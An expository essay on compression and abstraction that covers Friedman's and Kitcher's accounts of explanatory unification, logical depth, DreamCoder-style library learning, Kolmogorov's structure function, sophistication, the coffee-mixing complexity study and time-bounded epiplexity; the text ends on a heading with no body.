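Suppose fifty bodies fall down the airless shaft one after another, with a thousand readings of each. The plain tables take a million bits. Fifty separate two-part codes take 213,000 bits, of which the rules account for 13,000. Without air, all bodies fall with the same acceleration, so one 220-bit statement of the formula and g covers all fifty. Each body then needs only 40 bits for its own starting height and speed, which reduces the rules from 13,000 bits to 2,220.

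This unification shortens the model by 83% but the whole description by only 5%, because the corrections for instrument noise, which no law of motion could predict, still take 200,000 bits. An important discovery can make little difference to the total size of a description. It makes more difference when a new body is added, since a fifty-first body adds 40 bits to the model instead of 260.

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argues that unification is the essence of scientific explanation. His main example is the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Physicists once had to accept three separate facts about gases: how their pressure, volume and temperature are related (the Boyle–Charles law), how fast they diffuse (Graham's law), and how much heat it takes to warm them. The kinetic theory derives all three from the laws of mechanics,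 which also explain falling bodies and planetary orbits.

If the kinetic theory of gases had yielded only the Boyle–Charles law, Friedman says, it would have replaced one brute fact with another. The gain in understanding comes from having fewer independent facts to accept. This also answers the complaint that science never explains anything because its most basic laws remain unexplained. A strange basic law can still improve our understanding if it replaces several others.

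It is hard to say what counts as one law, because someone could join the Boyle–Charles law and Graham's law with the word "and" and call the result a single law. Friedman replies that a statement counts as several laws if it splits into parts that scientists could have sufficient grounds to accept without having sufficient grounds to accept the whole. Each gas law has its own experimental support, so joining them does not reduce the number of laws. Using description length leads to the same conclusion without counting laws, since fifty separate rules still take 13,000 bits when written on one sheet of paper.

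The philosopher Philip Kitcher made the best-known objection to Friedman's definition in 1976. Under the definition, only unsplittable laws can explain anything. But physicists combine the Boyle–Charles law with the first law of thermodynamics to explain how an ideal gas expands when no heat enters or leaves it. The two laws have separate support, so their combination is splittable, and the definition wrongly rules out this explanation.

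Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, accept the counterexample but offer a repair that requires every part of the explaining statement to be needed for the derivation. The two laws together can then explain the expansion, as long as they also yield at least two other results with independent support. But together they cannot explain either law alone, because the derivation would not need the other law. Gemes (1994), in *Explanation, Unification, & Content*, had already claimed to make Friedman's account immune to such counterexamples by redefining what counts as part of a law's content. Roche and Sober think this change alone would not be enough.

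Roche and Sober also raise an objection that their own repair does not meet. Suppose one scientist has separate evidence for two laws and for a third that entails both, while another has evidence only for the third. On Friedman's account, the third law explains the other two for the first scientist but not for the second. Roche and Sober find this unacceptable, because whether one law explains another should not depend on who has done which experiments. Counting any possible evidence, instead of the evidence that somebody has, would be worse, because any general law would then split into separately acceptable parts, as a law about all planets splits into one about large planets and one about small ones, and no law would explain anything.

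### Counting patterns of argument

Kitcher developed a rival account of unification from 1981 onwards. *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, his fuller statement of 1989, counts patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is a template for a derivation, with blanks and instructions for filling them in. The falling bodies all fit one template, in which a body's starting height and speed fill the blanks and the formula gives its height at any later time.

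The best system of explanations derives as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that they tightly restrict which arguments fit them. Otherwise, a single template made entirely of blanks would count as the best system, because every argument would fit it.

Kitcher uses this test to decide which derivations are explanations. The length of a tower's shadow and the position of the Sun are enough to calculate the tower's height, but they don't explain it. The usual explanation describes how the builders planned the tower and what has happened to it since. The same pattern, tracing an object's origin and later changes, also accounts for the sizes of mountains, stars and animals. Adding a shadow pattern would yield no new conclusions, and replacing the usual pattern with it would lose many, because some objects cast no shadow.

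One could try to cheat by merging unrelated patterns into a single artificial one. Kitcher considers the claim that a sample of salt dissolved because a magician had put a spell on it. A contrived category, "either under a spell, or not under a spell and made of sodium chloride", would cover both that claim and the chemical explanation. Kitcher rules out such categories by allowing only those that scientists can use to generalise from observed cases to new ones. This resembles the problem of a programming language with convenient built-in commands. In both cases, someone must judge which basic terms are acceptable before measuring simplicity.

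The direction of time is a harder case for this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes an objection that Eric Barnes published in 1992. One can use Newton's laws to derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones. The two sets of derivations use the same laws and the same kinds of premises, so they unify equally well. Yet people normally think the present explains the future, and not the reverse.

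One reply is that the two directions are alike in fundamental physics, so the theory gives the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply does not help Kitcher, who wanted to derive ordinary judgments about cause and effect from unification. The objection also applies to structural compression, because a short rule can generate a whole history of planetary positions without identifying which events caused which.

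The philosopher David Lewis also asked what happens if the world isn't unified. Its real causes might be a jumble that a tidy theory would misrepresent. Kitcher replies with a substantial claim about causation, that there are no causal facts independent of the search for order. In his view, correct explanations are those that science would contain in the long run if it kept developing rationally, and they might need many patterns or only a few.

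Under minimum description length, a shared rule replaces separate ones only if it shortens the description of the data. Roche and Sober give a simple case in which the rules should stay separate. A rose and a fire hydrant may both be red, but their colors have unrelated causes.

### Short rules that take a long time to run

The formula for the falling ball gives any height in a few arithmetic steps, but other short rules take much longer to use. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Charles Bennett introduced logical depth, which measures how much computation it takes to produce an object from a nearly shortest description.

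Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, calls an object *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps is compressible by at least *s* bits. Those *s* bits are details that a fast program has to contain but a slower one could calculate. The definition covers all the fast programs because the shortest program might be unusually slow, while one only a few bits longer finishes quickly.

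A long string of zeros is shallow, since a short program prints it quickly. A long string of coin tosses is also shallow, since the best program contains the string and prints it. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett contrasts these strings with the second million digits of π, which look random. No known program for those digits is both small and fast, but a small, slow one calculates π, discards the first million digits and prints the next million. The digits may therefore be deep, though nobody has proved it.

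An extreme case is Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. Its first *n* binary digits contain enough information to determine which programs of up to *n* bits ever stop. A plain list of those answers would be exponentially longer. Yet omega is almost useless for looking up the answers, because extracting them takes impossibly long. A learner with limited running time may therefore need a longer description even if it already has the shortest one.

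Finding a rule can take a lot of computation even when running it takes little. Bennett calls an object cryptic if it is computationally difficult to work out a nearly shortest program from the object itself. Encrypted text is an example. Someone with the key and the original message can produce it quickly, but someone who sees only the encrypted text may have no practical way to discover either. More compute for the search would help that person, but more memory for storing the rule would not.

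### Finding shared rules with a library

Practical methods narrow the search for short rules in different ways. Symbolic regression looks for formulas that fit numerical data. Library learning works on many problems at once, looking for fragments that several solutions share and naming the useful ones so that later programs can call each as a single step.

DreamCoder, which Ellis and colleagues described in *DreamCoder* (2020) and published in 2021, is the best-known early system. It starts with a small programming language and a set of tasks, and it repeats three stages:

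1. In the waking stage, it tries to write a program for each task. A neural network suggests which components are likely to help, which spares the system from trying every combination.
2. In the first sleep stage, it compares the programs that worked and looks for parts they have in common. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of methods for writing programs automatically, explains the rule for choosing among them: the best new functions are those that let the system express its earlier solutions most compactly.
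3. In the second sleep stage, it trains the neural network to use the enlarged library. The training examples include "replays" of tasks it has solved and "dreams", which are new tasks made by running random combinations of library functions.

The system then searches for solutions to the tasks again. Some tasks it could not solve before may now have short solutions, and it can use these to build further functions.

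For example, suppose a language has 15 built-in operations and one spare symbol, so each step of a program takes 4 bits. Twenty programs of 12 steps take 960 bits. If they all contain the same six-step fragment, the system can define it once, using 24 bits, and use the spare symbol for it. Each program shrinks to seven steps, and the total, including the definition, falls to 584 bits. This is again a two-part code, in which the library is the model and the shortened programs describe the tasks.

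The reduction in search is far greater. There are about 130 trillion possible 12-step programs in the original language, but only about 270 million seven-step programs in the enlarged one. A new task that needs the same fragment is therefore almost 500,000 times easier to solve by brute force. But when a seven-step program doesn't need the new function, the extra symbol increases the number of candidates by 57%, which is a reason to add only the fragments that many programs use.

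The researchers applied DreamCoder to standard programming exercises, to drawing and building tasks, and to problems from which it learned basic languages for recursive programming, vector algebra and physics. Its work on earlier problems produced reusable rules that reduced the computation needed for later searches. However, people had to choose its tasks and starting language, and it could extract shared parts only from problems it had already solved.

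*Atomic Units of X* (2026) describes LILO, a later library-learning system that uses a language model to help write programs, then a separate compression step to find the parts they share. LILO also documents the new functions automatically, which makes the library easier for people to interpret.

DreamCoder first finds solutions and then looks for what they share, so it can miss a common rule if the solutions it happens to find don't show it. For example, it might double a number by adding it to itself but triple one by multiplying it by 3, and miss that multiplication works for both. The method in *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) instead checks whether there is any library in which every task has some solution. The paper proves that this kind of question is decidable in certain cases, which means that an algorithm can always settle it, though not necessarily quickly.

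Learners outside the laboratory rarely see all their tasks at the start. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies people and systems based on language models that have to build their libraries as they go, without knowing which tasks will come next. Compressing past solutions is then only a guide to what will be useful, because how often a fragment appeared in past solutions may not predict how often it will appear in later ones.

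## Whether the two senses are really distinct

A rate-limited code groups cases, while a library-learning system searches for rules that its cases share. Both produce a shorter description, so they might be two versions of one operation. Philosophers debated a similar question long before information theory.

### Emptier groups and fuller laws

On the traditional account, which goes back to Aristotle, people form concepts by comparing things, keeping the shared features and dropping the rest. For example, they form the concept "tree" from oaks, beeches and birches. In *Substance and Function and Einstein's Theory of Relativity*, a translation of two earlier works, the first from 1910, Cassirer (1923) describes where this procedure leads. Each more general concept covers more things and keeps fewer features. The last concept, "something", covers everything and has no content, just as a scheme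 with a single category carries zero bits of information.

The account also makes concepts a by-product of weakness. If memory kept every detail of every tree, a new tree would never seem quite the same as an old one, so people would owe their concepts to a "fortunate gift of forgetfulness". This is close to Genewein and Braun's argument that groups appear when a decision-maker can't tell things apart, and to the first premise of the claim about compute. Cassirer thought this dependence on weakness was a reason to reject the account, because thinking would then only take people further from the things they wanted to understand.

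Dropping features also doesn't guarantee a useful group. In an example from the philosopher Hermann Lotze, cherries and meat are both red, juicy and edible, but grouping them on that basis explains nothing about either. Any comparison needs a point of view, which the things compared don't supply but a purpose can. A laundry that sorts clothes by stain might treat cherries and meat alike, and a driver at a junction needs to know only whether to stop or go. Lotze's example is an objection to coarse-graining only if one expects a group to explain its members, as Cassirer expects of a scientific concept.

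His alternative comes from mathematics. In the eighteenth century, Johann Heinrich Lambert observed that mathematicians who make a formula more general keep all the special cases and can derive them again. The conic sections, the curves one gets by slicing a cone, are an example. One equation for them is

y² = 2px + (e² − 1)x²,

where *p* sets the size of the curve and *e* its shape. The curve is a circle if *e* is 0, an ellipse if *e* is between 0 and 1, a parabola if *e* is exactly 1 and a hyperbola if *e* is greater than 1. Someone who drops every feature on which the four differ has something like "smooth curve" left, which is no help in drawing any of them. With the equation, one can draw them all, and see how a circle stretches into an ellipse as *e* rises from 0.

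In a smaller example from the logician Moritz Drobisch, the task is to find two positive whole numbers that add up to 25, one divisible by 2 and the other by 3. The answers are 22 − 6*z* and 6*z* + 3, where *z* is 0, 1, 2 or 3, which gives exactly four pairs: 22 and 3, 16 and 9, 10 and 15, and 4 and 21. Cassirer uses the term "concrete universality" for a general formula that contains its cases in this way. Laino (2024) traces the idea back through Drobisch to Hegel in *The Early Cassirer and Hegel's «Concrete Universal» in the Philosophy of Mathematics*.

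Cassirer tries to extend the idea to ordinary concepts. Lotze had noted that people form the concept "metal" by replacing the yellow of gold and the density of lead with "some colour" and "some density", not by deciding that metal has no colour or density. This leaves blanks to fill in for each metal. But a blank is weaker than an equation. The value of *e* fixes the shape of the whole curve, whereas knowing that a metal is yellow isn't enough to work out its density. To recover the individual metals from the concept, we would need either a law that connects their properties or a list of them.

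### Piaget's operations and the painters' new subjects

Two other distinctions resemble this one but do not match it. In *Genetic Epistemology*, the psychologist Piaget (1968) argues that to know something is to understand the transformations that produce it, and he rejects the view that knowledge is a copy of reality. He distinguished empirical abstraction, which takes properties such as colour from objects, from reflective abstraction, which starts from what a person does with objects. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Reflective abstraction* defines the term as deriving knowledge by reflecting on one's own operations, for example on how actions relate to their results.

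Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets fits that description. It relies on one-to-one correspondence, which pairs each member of one collection with one member of another. Piaget points out that Cantor didn't invent this operation, since young children show the beginnings of it and early societies used it for trade. Cantor found it in his own thinking and applied it to infinite collections. Pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on matches all the whole numbers with the even ones, which led him to the first infinite number.

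Piaget distinguished abstractions by where they come from, whereas the distinction between coarse-graining and structural compression is about what an abstraction does to a description. The two distinctions do not always match. Kepler's ellipse came from observations of a planet, yet it is a compact rule. Reflective abstraction also discards detail, because a child who grasps pairing in general has to ignore the particular eggs and egg cups.

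Stuart and Kozlov, in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, distinguish "subtractive" from "generative" abstraction in science. In subtractive abstraction, which is close to coarse-graining, a modeller leaves out some features of a pendulum, say, and uses the simpler model to learn about that pendulum. The term "generative" comes from abstract art and does not refer to finding a generating rule. Kandinsky and Mondrian sometimes began with a landscape or a tree, but the process generated a new subject for the painting, such as a feeling or a kind of harmony.

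Stuart and Kozlov's main scientific case is a neuroengineering laboratory that the philosopher Nancy Nersessian studied. The researchers wanted to know how brains learn, so they grew mouse neurons in a dish fitted with 60 electrodes. The neurons kept firing in bursts across the whole dish, which the researchers took for noise. To understand the bursts, one researcher built a computer model of the dish, with 1,000 simulated neurons and about 50,000 connections. The model showed about ten kinds of burst, and these became the new object of study. Stuart and Kozlov argue that it then made no sense to improve the model by putting back details of a real brain, because the researchers had stopped modelling one.

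They also describe subtractive abstraction as reversible, since a modeller can add the missing details back. But the modeller must still have those details, because a coarse-grained description doesn't include them. Generative abstraction can involve either discarding detail or finding compact structure. The researchers dropped many details when they moved from the brain to the dish, and they might have found a compact law of bursts, but changing the object of study doesn't guarantee either result.

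### One without the other

Coarse-graining can occur without structural compression. Suppose a computer scatters 1,000 points at random over a square and records each with 20 bits, 10 for each coordinate. A clustering program then divides them into 16 groups of neighbouring points and keeps only each group's centre and each point's group. The centres take 320 bits and the memberships 4,000, so the description shrinks from 20,000 bits to 4,320. The exact positions are lost, and the grouping reveals no rule for where the points lie, because there is none. In other data, the groups might be a clue to a law, as groups of similar animals can be a clue to common descent, but the program returns 16 groups whether or not there is a law to find.

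The reverse case is a pseudorandom sequence, which looks irregular but comes from a short rule. One such rule multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 0, it gives

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9

and then begins again. With well-chosen larger constants, a rule of the same form runs through all 4.3 billion numbers of 32 bits before it repeats. A program of a few hundred bits can therefore replace a table of 137 billion bits. It returns every entry exactly and treats no two different tables as the same. (An observer without enough time to find the rule may take the output of a good generator for noise.)

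### A law without its corrections

A critic could accept both cases but object that they are extremes. Most useful laws leave a residual, and a two-part code seems to perform both operations at once. The rule for the falling ball took 260 bits, and the corrections for instrument noise took another 4,000. The rule alone fits 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ different tables of readings equally well and doesn't distinguish between them, so discarding the corrections is by definition a coarse-graining. Likewise, the equation for conic sections describes a whole family of curves if *p* and *e* are left unspecified.

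The objection also works in the other direction, since any coarse-graining becomes a two-part code when the detail it discarded is added back. For the table of Mars's positions, that detail is where within its zodiac sign or degree the planet was each day.

| First part | Bits in the first part | Bits to restore the arcseconds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The zodiac sign for each day | 365,000 | 1.55 million | 1.9 million |
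| The degree for each day | 820,000 | 1.1 million | 1.9 million |
| Twelve numbers and a program | A few thousand | 550,000 | 550,000 |

All three first parts are lossy on their own, so the critic is right that a law without its corrections belongs with the rounded tables. But the total code lengths differ, because rounding only moves bits from one part of the code to the other, while the orbit makes the whole code shorter. A description is coarser the more its first part leaves open, but it captures structure if and only if the whole code, with the missing detail put back, is shorter than the data.

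### Kolmogorov's structure function

Kolmogorov proposed a way to study both quantities together in 1974, in a few lines that he never expanded. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, worked out the theory. A model of a string *x* is any finite set *S* of strings that contains *x*. K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of *S* and stops, and log₂|S| is the number of bits needed to say which member is *x*. The structure function gives the best result for each limit α on the length of the model:

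h_x(α) = the minimum of log₂|S|, over all sets *S* that contain *x* and have K(S) ≤ α.

Suppose a string of 1,000 binary digits contains 100 1s in no particular order. If the model specifies only the string's length, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Adding the number of 1s narrows these to about 2⁴⁶⁴. That number can be anything from 0 to 1,000, so stating it takes about 10 bits, and it reduces the remaining uncertainty by about 536 bits.

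No other information about the string can be given in so few bits. If the 2⁴⁶⁴ candidates are put in a list, one bit identifies the half that contains the string, another identifies the half of that half, and so on. Each further bit removes exactly one bit of uncertainty.

| What the model states | Bits in the model | Bits to pick out the string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
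| The number of 1s | 10 | 464 | 474 |
| The number of 1s and 100 halvings of the list | 110 | 364 | 474 |
| The string itself | 474 | 0 | 474 |

(The figures leave out the short programs that make use of these numbers.)

On a graph, h_x falls steeply at first and then follows a straight line on which the total stays at K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of the string. Any model on that line is an algorithmic sufficient statistic, and the shortest is the minimal sufficient statistic. In this example it is the number of 1s, just as the number of heads was the minimal sufficient statistic for a coin's bias. The algorithmic version doesn't depend on choosing a question first, because it covers every regularity that a program could use to shorten the description.

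If the string had more structure, the curve would have another steep stretch. For example, if all the 1s were in the first half, briefly stating that would reduce the candidates from 2⁴⁶⁴ to about 2³⁵⁶, which saves over a hundred bits. The drop is even steeper for the ball's readings, where moving from a straight line to the free-fall formula added 20 bits to the model and removed 13,000 from the residual.

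A model can be correct and still miss a regularity. If every tenth digit is a 1 and the others are 0, the string again has 100 ones, but it is far from typical of such strings. Vereshchagin and Vitányi measure the mismatch by taking log₂|S| and subtracting the number of bits it would really take to pick the string out of the set. When the 1s are in random places, both numbers are about 464 and the mismatch is close to zero. When they are evenly spaced, a few dozen bits at most can pick out the string, so the mismatch is over 400. They prove that the smallest mismatch available at each model length is

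h_x(α) + α − K(x),

and that the set with the fewest candidates achieves it. So the best way to spend a limited number of bits on a model is also the way that leaves the fewest regularities unexplained. These results hold only up to an error that grows with the logarithm of the string's length. For 1,000 digits that error could be as large as the 10 bits that state the count, so the example shows the shape of the curve better than its exact position.

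### Two quantities on one curve

The structure function shows coarse-graining and structural compression on the same graph, but they remain distinct. The height of the curve shows how much detail a model leaves open, and the steep stretches show where a few bits of model replace many bits of data. For a typical string of 1,000 coin tosses, the curve is a straight line. However coarse or fine the description, the model and the remaining detail together never take fewer than 1,000 bits. For a pseudorandom string, the curve drops to zero as soon as the model is large enough to include the generator, so there is no remaining detail to discard.

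When the space for a model is limited, the two operations work together. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of sending a picture of rain through a narrow channel. The sender can transmit only the fact that the picture shows rain and let the receiver place the drops at random. The new picture has different drops but serves the same purpose. The sender chose which detail to discard by finding what is regular in the picture.

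The curve also distinguishes between using a larger model to capture a regularity and using it to describe noise. Capacity here means model size only, since the theory allows unlimited running time. As α increases, the set of candidates shrinks, so the model distinguishes the data from more alternatives, as the resolution reading of the compute claim predicts. On a steep stretch of the curve, this improvement comes from a regularity, but beyond the minimal sufficient statistic every added bit describes noise. The larger model makes finer distinctions in both cases, so a researcher would also need to check the total length to tell them apart.

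### How much of a string is structure

The length of the minimal sufficient statistic is a measure of structure, called sophistication. Moshe Koppel defined a version of it in the 1980s:

soph_c(x) = the minimum of K(S), over all sets *S* that contain *x* and have K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c.

The constant *c* allows the two-part code to be slightly longer than the shortest program. The string with 100 ones in random places has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 474 bits but a sophistication of only about 10. A typical string of coin tosses has a sophistication close to zero, because "any string of this length" is a sufficient model. *Meaningful Information* shows that, at the opposite extreme, some strings have almost no accidental information, and the simplest explanation of such a string is the string itself.

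Nobody can point to a highly sophisticated string, and the proof that such strings exist doesn't yield a usable example. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), the sophistication that anyone could prove for a particular string is often limited to a few thousand bits, while large AI models encode terabytes of information. Sophistication is also unstable, because a slight increase in *c* can make it fall from nearly the full length of a string to almost nothing (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, 2014). One remedy is to add *c* to the sophistication and choose the value of *c* that gives the smallest sum.

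Other difficulties concern the definition itself. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) warns that practical estimates depend on what one accepts as an adequate model. *Two problems for sophistication* (2015) finds many of the proposed measures unsound and suggests that no objective measure may be possible. If so, people can still tell whether a code has become shorter, but how they divide its bits between structure and noise may depend partly on the description language they choose.

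### Cream in coffee

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette needed a computable measure of structure. When someone pours cream into coffee, the cup starts with two plain layers and ends as a uniform mixture, and both are easy to describe. The swirls and tendrils that form in between are not easy to describe. Entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, doesn't follow this rise and fall in complexity, because it keeps rising until the liquids are fully mixed.

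They simulated the cup as a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, each cell holds one particle, and at each step the program swaps a randomly chosen pair of neighbouring cream and coffee particles. In the non-interacting version, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number may share a cell.

To measure structure, Aaronson and colleagues blurred the picture, replacing each cell with the average of the cells in a square around it, and sorted the averages into three shades: mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream. They then compressed the blurred picture with the program gzip and recorded the file size. They used the compressed size of the original picture to estimate entropy.

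Both steps were necessary. Without blurring, the fully mixed cup produces the largest file, because gzip has to record the position of every particle in a random arrangement. Blurring alone leaves nothing to compare, because the blurred picture has the same number of cells at every stage. With both steps, the file grew as the liquids began to mix and shrank again as they became uniform. Its maximum size increased in proportion to the width of the cup.

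Aaronson and colleagues describe this measure as a very restricted form of sophistication. Pictures that look the same when blurred form a set, and the compressed file describes that set. Measuring sophistication would require searching for the best set, whereas the researchers fixed theirs in advance. They concede that the choice of blur seems arbitrary and may reflect the quirks of human eyesight. They defend it by arguing that particles affect only their neighbours, so averaging over neighbouring cells follows the way the system works.

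The non-interacting cup shows how dropping detail can expose a law, as averaging over molecules does for pressure and temperature. Each cream particle wanders independently, so the expected amount of cream in a block of cells depends only on the block's height in the cup and the time since pouring. In a large block the random differences nearly cancel out. Aaronson and colleagues prove that the chance of a block *L* cells wide being off by more than one part in *G* of its area is less than

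2e^(−L²/3G²).

If the cup is a million cells wide and the picture has ten shades, blocks a few hundred cells wide make an error anywhere in the picture extremely unlikely. A program can then calculate the whole blurred picture to within one shade from the cup's width and the number of steps. Even after a trillion steps, those two numbers take only about 60 bits, while the original picture has a trillion cells.

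The first measurements seemed to contradict this proof, because the file size also rose and fell in the non-interacting cup. This was an artifact of sorting the averages into shades. Where the average was close to the boundary between two shades, tiny fluctuations pushed neighbouring cells into different shades, and the resulting speckle made the gzip file larger. The researchers switched to seven shades and changed any cell within one shade of its row's most common value to that value. The apparent structure then disappeared from the non-interacting cup but remained in the interacting one.

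That makes the interacting result more credible but doesn't prove it. The size of a compressed file gives only an upper limit on complexity, and gzip would not have found the short calculation for the non-interacting cup either. A similar law might exist for the interacting cup.

Sophistication, by contrast, stays low throughout the coffee's mixing. A short program can specify the starting layers and the rule for swapping particles, and the state of the cup after a given number of steps is almost always a typical outcome of that program. The best model is therefore "an outcome of this process after so many steps", and the exact shape of every tendril belongs to the residual. Aaronson and colleagues point out that this argument fails if the programs have limited resources. An observer without time to run the process has to describe the tendrils directly.

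## How more computing time changes the rules an observer can find

Finding a rule and using it both take computing time. An observer of half-mixed coffee may not have had time to work out how the particles swap places, or may know the rule but lack the time to run it. More time for either task can shorten the best available description of the data and never lengthens it, but the model inside that description can grow or shrink.

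### Searching for longer

Suppose a program searches for short descriptions of the earlier string of 1,000 binary digits, in which every tenth digit is a 1. It starts with the string itself, which takes 1,000 bits. After a while it counts the 1s, which shortens the description to 474 bits. Much later it tries regular spacing and finds a description of perhaps 40 bits. If the program always keeps the shortest description it has found, the recorded length never rises. But the length might stay at 474 bits for a year before it drops, and because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, no general test could show during that year whether a shorter description existed.

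When the total description gets shorter, one of its two parts can still get longer. The 474-bit description had a 10-bit model, which was the count of 1s, and a 464-bit residual. The 40-bit description is all model and no residual, so the model grew by 30 bits while the total fell by 434.

### A two-part code with a time limit

Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication allow programs to run for as long as they like, so they can count a string as simple even if no real observer could exploit its simplicity. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, published in January 2026, Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues added a time limit to the two-part code. For a source *X* that produces strings of *n* bits, they consider every program *P* that can do two things within T(n) steps: calculate the probability it assigns to any given string, and generate random strings with those probabilities. The best program,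 P*, is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits it takes to encode the data using the program's probabilities. The two parts of this shortest code are

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure an observer with running time T can use. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, what still looks random to that observer. If two programs tie, the definition uses the shorter one, so moving noise from the residual into the model doesn't raise the epiplexity.

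Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability and a longer program does no better. The time-bounded entropy of *n* tosses is *n* bits. A source that produces either 010101… or 101010…, with equal probability, has little of either quantity. Epiplexity is high only when a long program can, within the time limit, predict the data much better than a short one.

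Finzi and colleagues show that the obvious way to put a time limit on sophistication fails. One version of sophistication describes a string by a program and an input, and counts only programs that stop on every input. This excludes a general-purpose interpreter, which would run forever on some inputs. An interpreter with a timer always stops, however, so the same short interpreter could serve as the model for every string, with all the details in its input. Every string would then have almost no sophistication. Epiplexity avoids this problem by requiring the program to calculate probabilities. Finding the probability that a timed interpreter prints a particular string would require trying an enormous number of inputs.

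A longer time limit never lengthens the shortest total, because every program that meets the old limit also meets the new one. Changes in the parts of that total are less predictable. Suppose an observer has a million bits of data, and as the time limit increases, the following programs become fast enough to meet it, one after another.

| Running time allowed | Best program | Program length | Residual | Total |
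|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Treat all strings as equally likely | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Medium | Use a catalogue of common patterns | 50,000 | 600,000 | 650,000 |
| Long | Apply the exact rule step by step | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

The total falls each time, but the epiplexity rises from 100 bits to 50,000 and then drops to 2,000. Even the time-bounded entropy can rise. If the slowest program left a residual of 610,000 bits instead of none, its total would be 612,000 bits, still less than the catalogue's 650,000.

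The split between model and residual can also be unstable at a single time limit. In *Financial Epiplexity*, which applies the idea to markets, Noguer i Alonso (2026) notes that several codes may come close to the shortest total length but divide it differently. Noguer i Alonso therefore selects the shortest model among the near-best codes, and uses the total saving instead of the model's length to bound trading profits.

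### Strings that only look random

A cryptographic pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a long string that no efficient program can reliably tell from coin tosses. A program is efficient in this sense if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The multiply-and-add generator described earlier does not meet this standard of security. An observer with unlimited time can describe a million-bit output using only the 256-bit key and the generator's short program.

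An efficient observer without the key is much worse off. For a generator that stretches *k* bits to *n*, Finzi and colleagues prove that

n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + nε,

where *c* is a constant and ε is the tiny advantage an efficient program could have in telling the output from coin tosses. Nearly all of the million bits look random, and there is almost no structure to learn.

The proof turns any successful predictor into a test for randomness. A program's probabilities must add up to one, so it can favour only a few strings. For example, it can save ten bits or more on at most one string in 1,024, and real coin tosses will rarely produce one of those strings. If the generator produced them much more often, the program could tell the generator's output from coin tosses, which no efficient program can do. Adding up the chances of saving at least one bit, two bits, three bits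 and so on gives an average saving of at most about one bit plus *n*ε, so a long program could never save enough to make up for its own length.

The theorem applies only if secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Under a similar assumption, the paper also proves that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *n*. This guarantees little structure, since the base-2 logarithm of a billion is only about 30. The evidence for large amounts of structure comes from experiments.

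### Reading structure from a training curve

Searching every program within a time limit is impossible in practice, so Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks and estimated the length of the resulting models. They based this estimate on the training process rather than on a list of each network's parameters, because a huge network trained on a few examples has billions of parameters but has learned very little.

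During training, a network predicts one token after another, where a token may be a piece of text, a pixel or a cell in a grid. Its loss is the average number of bits it needs to encode the next token. The simpler of their two estimates comes from the prequential code, which encodes each item using a model trained on the earlier ones. It takes the area under the loss curve above the final loss:

|P| ≈ the sum over training of (loss at that point − final loss).

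If the loss falls steadily from 8 bits per token to 5 over the first ten million tokens and then levels off, the area is 15 million bits. The area is large only if the loss falls substantially over many tokens. It is small for coin tosses, where the loss never falls, and for a simple repeating pattern, where the loss falls almost at once.

This estimate is only a heuristic. It subtracts one upper limit from another, so the difference need not be an upper limit. The estimate also does not guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time allowed.

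The stricter estimate uses two networks, a teacher trained on real data and a student trained on examples it generates itself. At each step the student generates a numbered list of candidate examples, and the teacher selects one so that the selected examples follow the teacher's probabilities. The code records only the number of the selected candidate. That number takes almost no bits if the student and teacher already assign similar probabilities, so the code grows mainly where the student still differs from the teacher. Anyone with the recorded numbers and the starting settings can rebuild the student exactly.

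*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes this method in full. The method is usually two to ten times slower than ordinary training. The simpler method's estimate is typically several times larger, but in the original experiments the two methods mostly ranked datasets in a similar order.

Rebuilding a network means repeating its training, so these estimates include training compute in the running time. A network with *N* parameters takes about 6*N* operations for each training token and 2*N* for each token it later encodes. For each budget, the researchers looked for the network size and amount of training that gave the shortest total. The budgets didn't include the many trial runs needed to find good settings.

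Qiu and colleagues point out that the measured code can only grow during training, even if the network forgets what it learned earlier. This limitation matters for any claim about unification. If a network replaced ten special rules with one general rule halfway through training, the code would still include the bits used to learn all eleven. The estimated epiplexity can fall with more compute only if a different training run becomes the best one. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that training a network directly for structure would require a signal that takes little compute to calculate for each batch, and neither method provides one.

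### Three automata with eight-bit rules

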